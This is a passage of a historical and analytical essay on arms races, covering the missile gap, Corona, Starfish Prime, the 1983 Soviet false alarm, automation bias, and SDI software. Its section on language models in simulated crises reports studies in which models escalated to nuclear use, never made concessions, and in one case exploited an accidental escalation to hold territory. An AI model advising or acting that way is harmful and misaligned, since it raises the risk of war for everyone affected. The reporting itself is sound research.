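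The table shows how the forecasts changed. Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history from the early 1970s that the agency later declassified. The figures are for launchers with a missile ready to fire, except the 1957 and August 1960 estimates, which are for missiles.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force forecast for mid-1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
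|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Real number** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so the "main" figures in that row are the CIA's. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* puts the real Soviet force at two ICBMs at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four by the middle of that year. Either way, the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

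American analysts tracked the missile's test flights by radar and intercepted its radio signals, which let them work out its range, weight and reliability. They knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Nobody had found a launch site outside the test range, but the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, had photographed only part of the country, so there could have been sites in the areas it had missed. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force as big as the one in the forecasts might need up to 500,000 construction workers, which should have been hard to hide. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, admitted in a draft note in February 1961 that he would rather have given no numbers, but he thought the weapon was too important to leave them out.

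Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed a railway and a large base to support it, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tank for long. American analysts later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. In the terms of the stag hunt, the Soviet Union was waiting while Americans, who suspected a crash programme, felt sure that it would rush. Soviet leaders were waiting for a better weapon, not holding back for the sake of peace, and their engineers pushed the replacement hard.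 In October 1960 one of the new missiles exploded at the test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the rocket forces.

### What the fear bought, and who gained from it

The Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The government also founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and it gave students new financial aid. The Air Force began to spread its bombers over more bases and planned to keep some in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959. The Soviet Union put its first ICBM on duty four months later, and it never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during the supposed missile gap.

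Some of this spending made sense anyway, because bombers parked in the open were vulnerable and the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. The record shows more about how much the United States bought, and how soon, than about whether it skipped tests. It is therefore good evidence that fear of a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but weaker evidence that such fear makes the weapons unreliable.

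Kaplan thinks American institutions had as much to do with the missile gap as anything the Soviet Union did. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would get most of the money. Officers in its bomber command claimed that the missing missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet test flights. Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, took Lanphier to see the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Lanphier objected that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was reliable, so the count had to be too low if the Soviet Union was about to deploy a hundred missiles. His reasoning was sound, but the forecast of a hundred missiles was wrong.

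Secrecy made it harder to settle the argument. President Eisenhower had seen the bomber gap prove false and knew what the U-2 had photographed, but he could not tell Symington about the plane. John F. Kennedy, campaigning for the presidency in October 1960, said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Even careful analysts overestimated the Soviet force. At RAND, which worked for the Air Force and received mainly Air Force figures, strategists checked their conclusions by assuming a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this left a generous margin for error, and did not know that Army and Navy analysts expected about 50.

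Greg Thielmann, a former American diplomat and Senate intelligence staffer who wrote the Arms Control Association's article, also emphasises politics. The Air Force benefited from high estimates and the Democrats from quoting them, and in his view each reinforced the other. In a 1968 paper, the CIA instead blamed the crisis on the surge in Soviet rocketry and said the intelligence estimates had contributed to it but not caused it.

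The Soviet launches explain why Americans were afraid, but not why the armed services drew such different estimates from the same evidence. In June 1961, the Air Force credited the Soviet Union with at least 120 launchers, while the Army and Navy credited it with "a few". British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs, although they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. Domestic interests therefore seem to have mattered a great deal to the size of the gap, if not to its existence. But the Army and Navy had interests too, since a small Soviet missile force left more money for them. The head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, so the Navy's low estimate may have owed as much to a habit of doubting Soviet capabilities as to insight.

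### How Corona corrected the error

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. The replacement, a secret satellite programme called Corona, was already being tested. The CIA and the Air Force ran it together, and Eisenhower had approved it in February 1958.

A Corona satellite took photographs on film, which had to come back to Earth for processing. The exposed film wound into a capsule, which separated from the satellite, fell through the atmosphere and opened a parachute. An aircraft then caught the parachute in mid-air. If the aircraft missed, a ship or helicopter could try to recover the capsule from the sea. The film then went to a CIA centre for analysis.

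The first eight CORONA missions with cameras, beginning in June 1959, produced no pictures. McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, describes an engine that burned for too long, a satellite that tumbled and a parachute that tore. Using the satellites long before they were reliable was the right decision, because a failure wasted money and a few weeks but could not start a war.

The ninth attempt, launched on 18 August 1960, succeeded, and an aircraft caught the satellite's capsule the next day. The 3,000 feet of film inside covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together had photographed. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's. The early cameras could not make out anything smaller than about 25 to 40 feet across, but they could show an airfield or a large building site.

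This first film did not settle the missile question. A flight in December brought back the first satellite picture of an ICBM site. In the spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's great ICBM force barely existed. Analysts were reluctant to rely on one man's word. To confirm that there were so few missiles, they needed pictures of most of the places where missiles might be.

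By September 1961 they had enough. The estimate of that month, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), explains the reasoning:

- Analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.
- They had found three ICBM complexes, all still under construction.
- The launch pads at these sites resembled a new pad at the test range, which seemed to be for the smaller missile. That missile was still being tested, so the sites could not yet be a working force.
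- The most advanced site must have been started in autumn 1959, which meant that a complex took about two years to build. A large force could not appear overnight.

The agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. They also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, still inferring Soviet strength from its view of Soviet intentions. One of its reasons was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy pointed to a substantial missile force.

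The correction mattered for crisis instability. Earlier estimates had put the greatest danger in 1961, when the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, but an expert panel now advised that it had too few ICBMs for a first strike. Learning that the Soviet Union was far behind removed the main argument for a crash programme, although in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

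### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, roughly the altitude of the International Space Station. President Kennedy wanted a treaty to ban such tests. But the Soviet Union had broken a three-year pause in testing, and he gave in to advisers who wanted a display of strength, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

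The Starfish Prime explosion released an estimated 10²⁹ or so high-energy electrons, according to Stassinopoulos (2015), *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*. Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt around the planet, which irradiated satellites each time they passed through it. Seven satellites failed within months, mostly because their solar cells degraded. About two dozen were working at the time of the test, according to The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime*.

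The best-known of the damaged satellites was Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion. It received about 100 times the expected radiation dose, and some of its transistors failed. Engineers found a temporary workaround. The radiation also damaged Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and the Soviet Kosmos 5. The artificial belt lasted at least ten years, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*.

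The United States had deliberately created weaker radiation belts in 1958, so its scientists knew that Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons, but they misjudged how many and for how long. Starfish Prime is therefore a clearer example than the missile gap of a government acting, partly out of rivalry, before it understood the consequences. It also showed that a nuclear weapon in orbit is nearly useless for attacking only one country's satellites. The Soviet Union set off its own high-altitude explosion over Kazakhstan in October 1962, creating another, shorter-lived belt.

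### What the rivals agreed to

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Historians usually attribute the treaty more to public fear of radioactive fallout and to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than to the lost satellites. The treaty was also fairly easy to check, because each side could detect explosions in the three forbidden places without entering the other's territory. A small underground test was easier to mistake for an earthquake, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out.

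In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In December it adopted a declaration of legal principles for space by consensus, including the principle that international law applies there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned these commitments into binding law. It has four main provisions that bear on military rivalry:

- States may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space.
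- They may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there.
- No state may claim any part of space as its territory.
- Governments are responsible for what their private companies do in space.

The 1967 ban on orbital bombs required neither side to give up much. An ICBM could reach its target in about half an hour and stayed on the ground, under guard, until launch. A bomb in low orbit would pass over its target only at certain times, and nobody could repair it. Rivals find it easier to renounce a weapon that neither badly wants, so the ban is a weak precedent for limits on systems that armed forces consider essential.

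The treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit and does not ban nuclear missiles from passing through space. The Belfer Center points out that the treaty also has no rules on anti-satellite weapons, close approaches by other satellites or cyberattacks. It does not provide for inspections of satellites in orbit, and its requirement of peaceful use covers the Moon and other celestial bodies but not orbit. Governments still argue about how to fill these gaps.

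### Why both sides tolerated spy satellites

The Soviet government at first called satellite photography espionage. According to a document from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, the Soviet draft of an agreement on returning lost spacecraft would not have required countries to return any that carried spying equipment. The United States replied that looking down from space was no different from looking at a coast from the open sea, and that such observation was legal because, though military, it was not aggressive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* adds that Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, had said America would not object to Soviet satellites doing the same.

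Khrushchev had already weakened the Soviet case against satellite overflights. At a summit in Paris in May 1960, days after the U-2 was shot down, the French president Charles de Gaulle remarked that Soviet satellites crossed France every day without his permission. Khrushchev answered that he cared only about manned craft, according to War on the Rocks. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. The Soviet Union had set the precedent by flying Sputnik over other countries without asking their permission.

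The Soviet Union had working spy satellites of its own from 1962, so it now had something to lose from a ban. By the end of 1963 it had dropped its demand to outlaw them. Neither the UN declaration nor the 1967 treaty forbids photography from orbit. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and promised, in their first treaties limiting nuclear arms, not to interfere with the satellites that let each side check how many missiles the other had without relying on its word.

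### Missiles can be counted, but software cannot

Corona worked because ICBM sites were large, fixed and took two years to build. Software has none of these properties. An observer cannot tell from a distance whether a satellite's software will misidentify debris as an attack until it does so. Photographs of a data centre can give a rough idea of a country's computing power, but they cannot show whether anyone tested the programs running there.

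The test flights are a closer comparison for AI in space than the photographs. In January 1960 Dulles told senators that around 20% of Soviet ICBM tests failed after launch, which he knew because Americans had watched the tests. Outsiders can also watch a satellite that steers itself and notice when it wastes fuel or comes too close to another. But developers do much of their testing in simulators that no foreigner can observe, and software that sorts missile warnings does nothing visible in the sky.

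A government that overestimates a rival's military AI could therefore stay wrong for longer than the four years it took to correct the belief in a missile gap. No equivalent of the Corona spy satellites exists to check the American prediction that Russia and China will test their AI less rigorously. A well-placed spy might help, as Penkovsky did. A rival's announcements are less useful, since an exaggerated claim about software is even harder to disprove than Khrushchev's claims about missiles.

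Despite that uncertainty, a feared lead can be real. The evidence that led American analysts to lower their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force in September 1961 also supported their estimate of Soviet shorter-range missiles. They put that force at about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe.

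## The Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had just launched five missiles at the Soviet Union. A Soviet officer had minutes to decide whether the report was true, whereas American analysts had taken four years to correct their mistake about Soviet missiles. The United States had launched none, and the satellite had probably picked up sunlight on clouds. The Soviet military had put the system on full duty the year before, while engineers were still struggling with its faults.

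### How the Oko satellites watched for missiles

An early-warning satellite has to distinguish the heat of a rocket engine from other infrared sources, including sunlight reflected off clouds and snow. American satellites, which first flew in 1970, did this while looking down at the Earth. The Soviet system, Oko ("Eye"), avoided most of the bright background by pointing its telescopes past the edge of the Earth at a "grazing" angle. The MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that once a missile had climbed five or ten miles, its flame stood out against black space.

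To get this view, each satellite followed an orbit that ranged from about 600 km to about 39,700 km above the Earth. It circled the Earth twice a day and spent most of its time high over the northern hemisphere. According to Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), a satellite could see a missile's flame against space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as viewed from the missile. That was true for about six hours a day. Watching the American missile bases around the clock therefore took at least four satellites, and the designers planned for nine so that several could watch at once.

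Podvig thinks poor Soviet sensors, the usual Western explanation for this design, were only part of the reason. A geostationary satellite looking down on the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory. Early Soviet satellites also failed so soon that the more expensive launch to geostationary orbit was poor value. And the military wanted warning only of a large attack by land-based missiles, since it did not think submarine missiles alone could cripple its forces.

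The grazing view should also have protected the sensors from reflected sunlight, because light from a cloud near the edge of the Earth passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of the infrared. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests why this protection failed. High clouds probably lay over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, above most of the absorbing air. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite Cosmos 1382 lined up so that the clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the sensor, as mirrors would.

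The three call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which saw the same missile fields from a different direction, so sun glint could not cause a false detection in both views at once. The designers had already used overlapping coverage partly to stop reflections from blinding every satellite at the same time, but they seem to have overlooked the possibility that glare could look like a launch.

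### On duty before it was reliable

Podvig's history leaves little doubt that Oko entered service before engineers had cured its faults.

| Year | State of the system |
|---|---|
| 1972–79 | 13 satellites launched, of which seven worked for more than 100 days |
| 1978 | Limited service begins, with never more than two satellites working |
| 1981 | Satellites move to orbits from which they can see the operational American missile bases |
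| 1982 | Seven satellites working; full combat duty begins |
| 1983 | False alarm |
| 1984 | First operational backup in geostationary orbit |
| 1987 | All nine planned places filled, plus the geostationary backup |

Before 1981 the satellites could probably detect test launches from California, but not launches from the bases that would fire in a war. Each also carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. Eleven of the first 31 satellites destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The software also had problems, and Podvig reports that they continued after the system went on full duty. The later explanation for the false alarm was that the software could not handle reflections of the sun properly.

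The pressure behind these dates is unclear. Podvig names none. Forden and colleagues write that the hardware had been "rushed into service", but they are reporting the view of Petrov, who believed the inquiry was meant to make him a scapegoat. The Soviet Union did have a motive to hurry. Its radars could see warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to act. Satellites could extend that to 30, and the United States had flown such satellites for more than a decade. Yet the Soviet Union drafted its plan in 1972 and took ten years to bring the system to full duty, which is slow for a crash programme. Oko is therefore weak evidence that rivalry rushed deployment, though it is good evidence that a state will rely on a warning system with serious faults.

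There was also a reasonable case for switching Oko on. The radars could still check its warnings, and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the false alarm was rare. Forden suggests that it may not have occurred before in the year or so since the system became operational. No laboratory test was certain to reveal it. But the military could have run the satellites for a full year, through every season, before connecting them to nuclear command. A false report from Oko went to people who might have to order a nuclear strike, whereas Corona's early failures had wasted only film and money.

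### What happened on 26 September

Relations between the superpowers were very poor. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. NATO was about to station new American missiles in Europe and was preparing an exercise, Able Archer 83, that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data. Shortly after midnight, the alarm sounded and the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. About 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards Petrov's command post, according to the Sun Journal. He shouted at them to sit down and get on with their work.

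Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. He had been trained to expect a massive American strike meant to overwhelm Soviet forces, and he later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He had also worked on the satellite system himself and did not trust it. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars showed nothing unusual either. At first, though, this was little evidence against an attack, and he had to form his first judgement without it. If satellites gave 30 minutes of warning and radars 15, the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack.

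Accounts differ on what Petrov did. His orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and Forden writes elsewhere that he refused to send the alert to his superiors. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he told them it was a false alarm. These versions may be compatible. Petrov's own account suggests that the General Staff telephoned him for information, so the computer may have sent them the warnings automatically. In that case he could not have withheld the alarm and could only have declined to confirm it.

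Petrov could not launch anything. His centre checked satellite warnings and forwarded the valid ones to the main early-warning command centre. Officers there, the General Staff and the political leadership could all have waited for the radars. Forden thinks commanders may not have wanted to start a war on data from a new and unfamiliar system. He also thinks they might have launched by mistake if the glint had produced hundreds of false missiles instead of five.

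How close the world came to war depends largely on how much Soviet commanders relied on early warning. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) recalls that when the system was complete, almost all Western observers concluded that launching on warning, before enemy warheads landed, was one of the main Soviet options. In his longer history of the system, Podvig describes a more modest role. The military built it to detect an attack big enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate and did not require it to catch isolated launches. If so, a warning of five missiles would probably not have triggered a response, whatever Petrov did.

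Podvig also co-wrote the article that calls the incident "all but disastrous", so he did not think it harmless. Most of the detail comes from Petrov's recollections, and there is little evidence of how the General Staff interpreted the alarm. Petrov's judgement seems to have removed a real danger, but the evidence does not seem to support the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

The army gave Petrov little reason to make the same decision again. His superiors first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to press reports collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

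### How much an alarm should be believed

A false alarm and a real attack may look the same on a screen, so the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm on any day and a 95% chance of detecting a real attack, and that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000. A million days would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 95 of them. On the other 999,900 days it would give 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack when the alarm sounds would be about 1%.

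If tension raises the prior chance of attack to 1 in 100, a million days would include 10,000 attacks, 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm would then mean a 49% chance of attack, although the satellites are no more reliable than before. In general, if p is the chance of attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is 0.95p/[0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)].

A one in 100 daily risk of war is enormous, because over a year it would amount to about a 97% chance of war. A frightened officer might believe the risk was that high for one night, but nobody could reasonably believe it for long.

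Petrov's other evidence fits into the same calculation. If only 1 real attack in 20 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five divides the odds of a real attack by ten. If the radars would have picked up a real attack within 15 minutes nine times out of ten, the fact that they had detected nothing by then divides the odds by roughly ten again.

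| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After seeing only five missiles | After the radars stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 9% | 1% |

Given these numbers, even an officer who thought war quite likely had good reason to wait for the radars. But the figures in the right-hand column applied only after a quarter of an hour, and under a rule of firing before the first warheads landed, that wait would have used up half the time available.

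Tension does more harm if both sides respond to it. When one country puts its bombers on alert because it fears an attack, the other has a reason to raise its estimate of p, and will then find its own false alarms more convincing. This adds to the spiral that Schelling described, in which frightened rivals make their warning systems more sensitive.

Petrov's rule of thumb, that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, could also have misled him. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a single rocket off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked to the crews like an American submarine missile meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. If a war might start with one missile, a count of five is weaker evidence of a false alarm. The rule was right in 1983, but a program that applied it would have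 ignored a small first strike.

### Trusting machines too readily

Petrov distrusted his equipment, partly because he knew it well. A future officer might doubt an AI system less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can persist when other information contradicts the system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is reliable.

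Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

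People changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But their measure counts switches to both good and bad advice, so it shows how much people followed the AI's advice and only indirectly how often that advice misled them.

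In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the civilians, and paid more attention to whether the adviser had been properly tested. In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough information to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

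Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets may have ignored bad advice mainly because they were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the civilians got only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who are good at the task switch their answers less often. A missile-warning officer has little chance to acquire that kind of skill, since nobody has ever seen a real nuclear attack on the screen.

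Reliability can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Oko's poor record kept Petrov alert. An officer whose system had been right every day for ten years would have far less reason to question it, and would usually be correct to trust it.

Accidents have happened both when people relied on automated systems and when they overruled them. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Its automated identification failed, and the organisation habitually relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,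 overruled it. Teaching officers to distrust computers would therefore only replace one error with the other. A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control would also do little if the human has no independent way to judge the warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Recognising a missile launch is a job for specialised software, but armed forces may also ask language models what a warning means and how to respond. Researchers have tried to learn how such advice might turn out by having the models play national leaders. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest, all five models escalated. Another study from that year, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts when both faced the same imagined crisis between the United States and China.

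In a more recent experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

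| Share of each model's games in which it reached the level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats.

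The accidents in Payne's simulation bear most directly on the 1983 false alarm. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew it was an accident, and the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by replacing the drastic but lesser steps it had chosen. The models sometimes treated their own accidents as an opportunity. Gemini reasoned that an unintended escalation had made it look reckless, and that it could use this impression to hold on to territory.

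In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Its output in one game included a remark that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Missile warning always involves a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in tests without one may give quite different advice when time is short.

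None of the models had Petrov's task, which was to decide whether a report was true, and a model asked only to do that might do well. The games also had limits. A deadline was a fixed turn on which the losing side would lose for good. It came as part of a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the scenario. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and a contest that ends with a winner rewards players for pressing on. Even so, the 2025 study of twelve models had found similar escalation in a different simulation, so Payne's result is less likely to come from one odd set of rules.

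### The case for more sensors and machine checks

Better technology also prevents false alarms from becoming wars. Forden counts four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995, and in three of them he credits early-warning satellites with helping to show that no attack was under way.

On 9 November 1979 somebody accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the computer that ran American warning programs. Screens at three command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Within minutes officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. During the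 Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, Russia still had enough satellites to watch the American missile fields all day. Forden infers that the satellites showed President Yeltsin that no larger attack was following.

The arithmetic supports this view. If a second sensor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 10,000 days. With a prior chance of attack of 1 in 10,000, an alarm from both would mean a 47% chance of attack, compared with 1% for an alarm from one alone. Officers who waited for both would face a hundredth as many false alarms, but they would miss almost 10% of real attacks instead of 5%.

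Most of the benefit depends on the two sensors failing for different reasons. If a shared weakness made both raise a false alarm together once in 1,000 days, their agreement would mean only about an 8% chance of attack. An AI program that rechecks the same satellite's data may catch a software error, but it is not a second sensor. If the light on the detector really does look like a rocket flame, the AI may repeat the original program's mistake. Oko's geostationary backup was a better check because it looked from another angle.

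AI could still help a good deal. A program given the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite could have warned Petrov within seconds that glint was likely. Ordinary software could do much of this, and Forden and colleagues report that Russia later changed its hardware and software to filter out such events. By 2000, Russia also had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to learn from. Machine learning is well suited to such records because it can learn what sunlit clouds look like from thousands of examples. It can also learn what a rocket looks like from test launches, but it cannot learn the pattern of a real nuclear attack from experience. The safest use is therefore to give officers reasons they can check for dismissing an alarm, rather than to filter alarms out unseen, as the "virtual operator" might.

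Adding checks also adds parts that can fail. After the training-tape incident, the Pentagon built a separate training facility so that mistake could not happen again. On 3 June 1980, less than seven months after the incident, a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Many officers took it less seriously than the first alarm because the figures made no sense. Software that merged the feeds into one consistent count would have hidden those discrepancies.

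## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the argument over its software

Six months before Petrov's false alarm, President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence whose computers would pick out Soviet missiles in flight, assign weapons in orbit to hit them and check the results, all within minutes. By 1993 the United States had spent more than $30 billion on this Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. The programme never put a working interceptor into orbit, but it provoked a careful argument among computer scientists about whether anyone could trust such software before it had been used in a war.

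### Why the superpowers had limited their defences

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It let each country defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned missile defences that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.

One reason to limit missile defences is that a modest shield is most useful to whoever attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one side also has a shield that can stop 100. Against a full attack the shield hardly matters, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the other side's missiles, only 100 are left to retaliate, and the shield can stop them all. The other side's obvious response is to build more missiles. If neither side has a shield,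 neither needs extra missiles to overcome one.

The treaty removed that motive but left others. Both countries kept adding warheads through the 1970s, mostly by fitting several to each missile. By the early 1980s some American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could cripple the US nuclear force, and in February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised Reagan to put more emphasis on defence. Reagan already favoured the idea when he took office, according to *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), a history by the Missile Defense Agency's own historian.

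### What Reagan wanted to put in orbit

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked scientists for a way to render nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether this was feasible. Its *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* lists battle management as one of six areas for research, alongside sensors and weapons.

The planners wanted at least three layers of defence, one for each part of a missile's flight:

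- In the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the missile is bright, fragile and still carries all its warheads, often about ten.
- In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes among decoys that may look just like them.
- In the terminal phase, the air slows the light decoys and exposes the real warheads, but the defence may have only 40 seconds left.

Only weapons in orbit could reach missiles over the Soviet Union in the boost phase. Planners considered lasers and other beams, but expected to start with small rockets that would destroy a missile by hitting it. A weapon in low orbit might reach targets within about 2,000 km, an area covering 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles rose from one place, 39 out of every 40 weapons would be too far away to help. These working figures come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report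 of a panel the Pentagon had asked to study how computers could run the battle.

### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust the software

One member of that panel, the computer scientist David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to military work.

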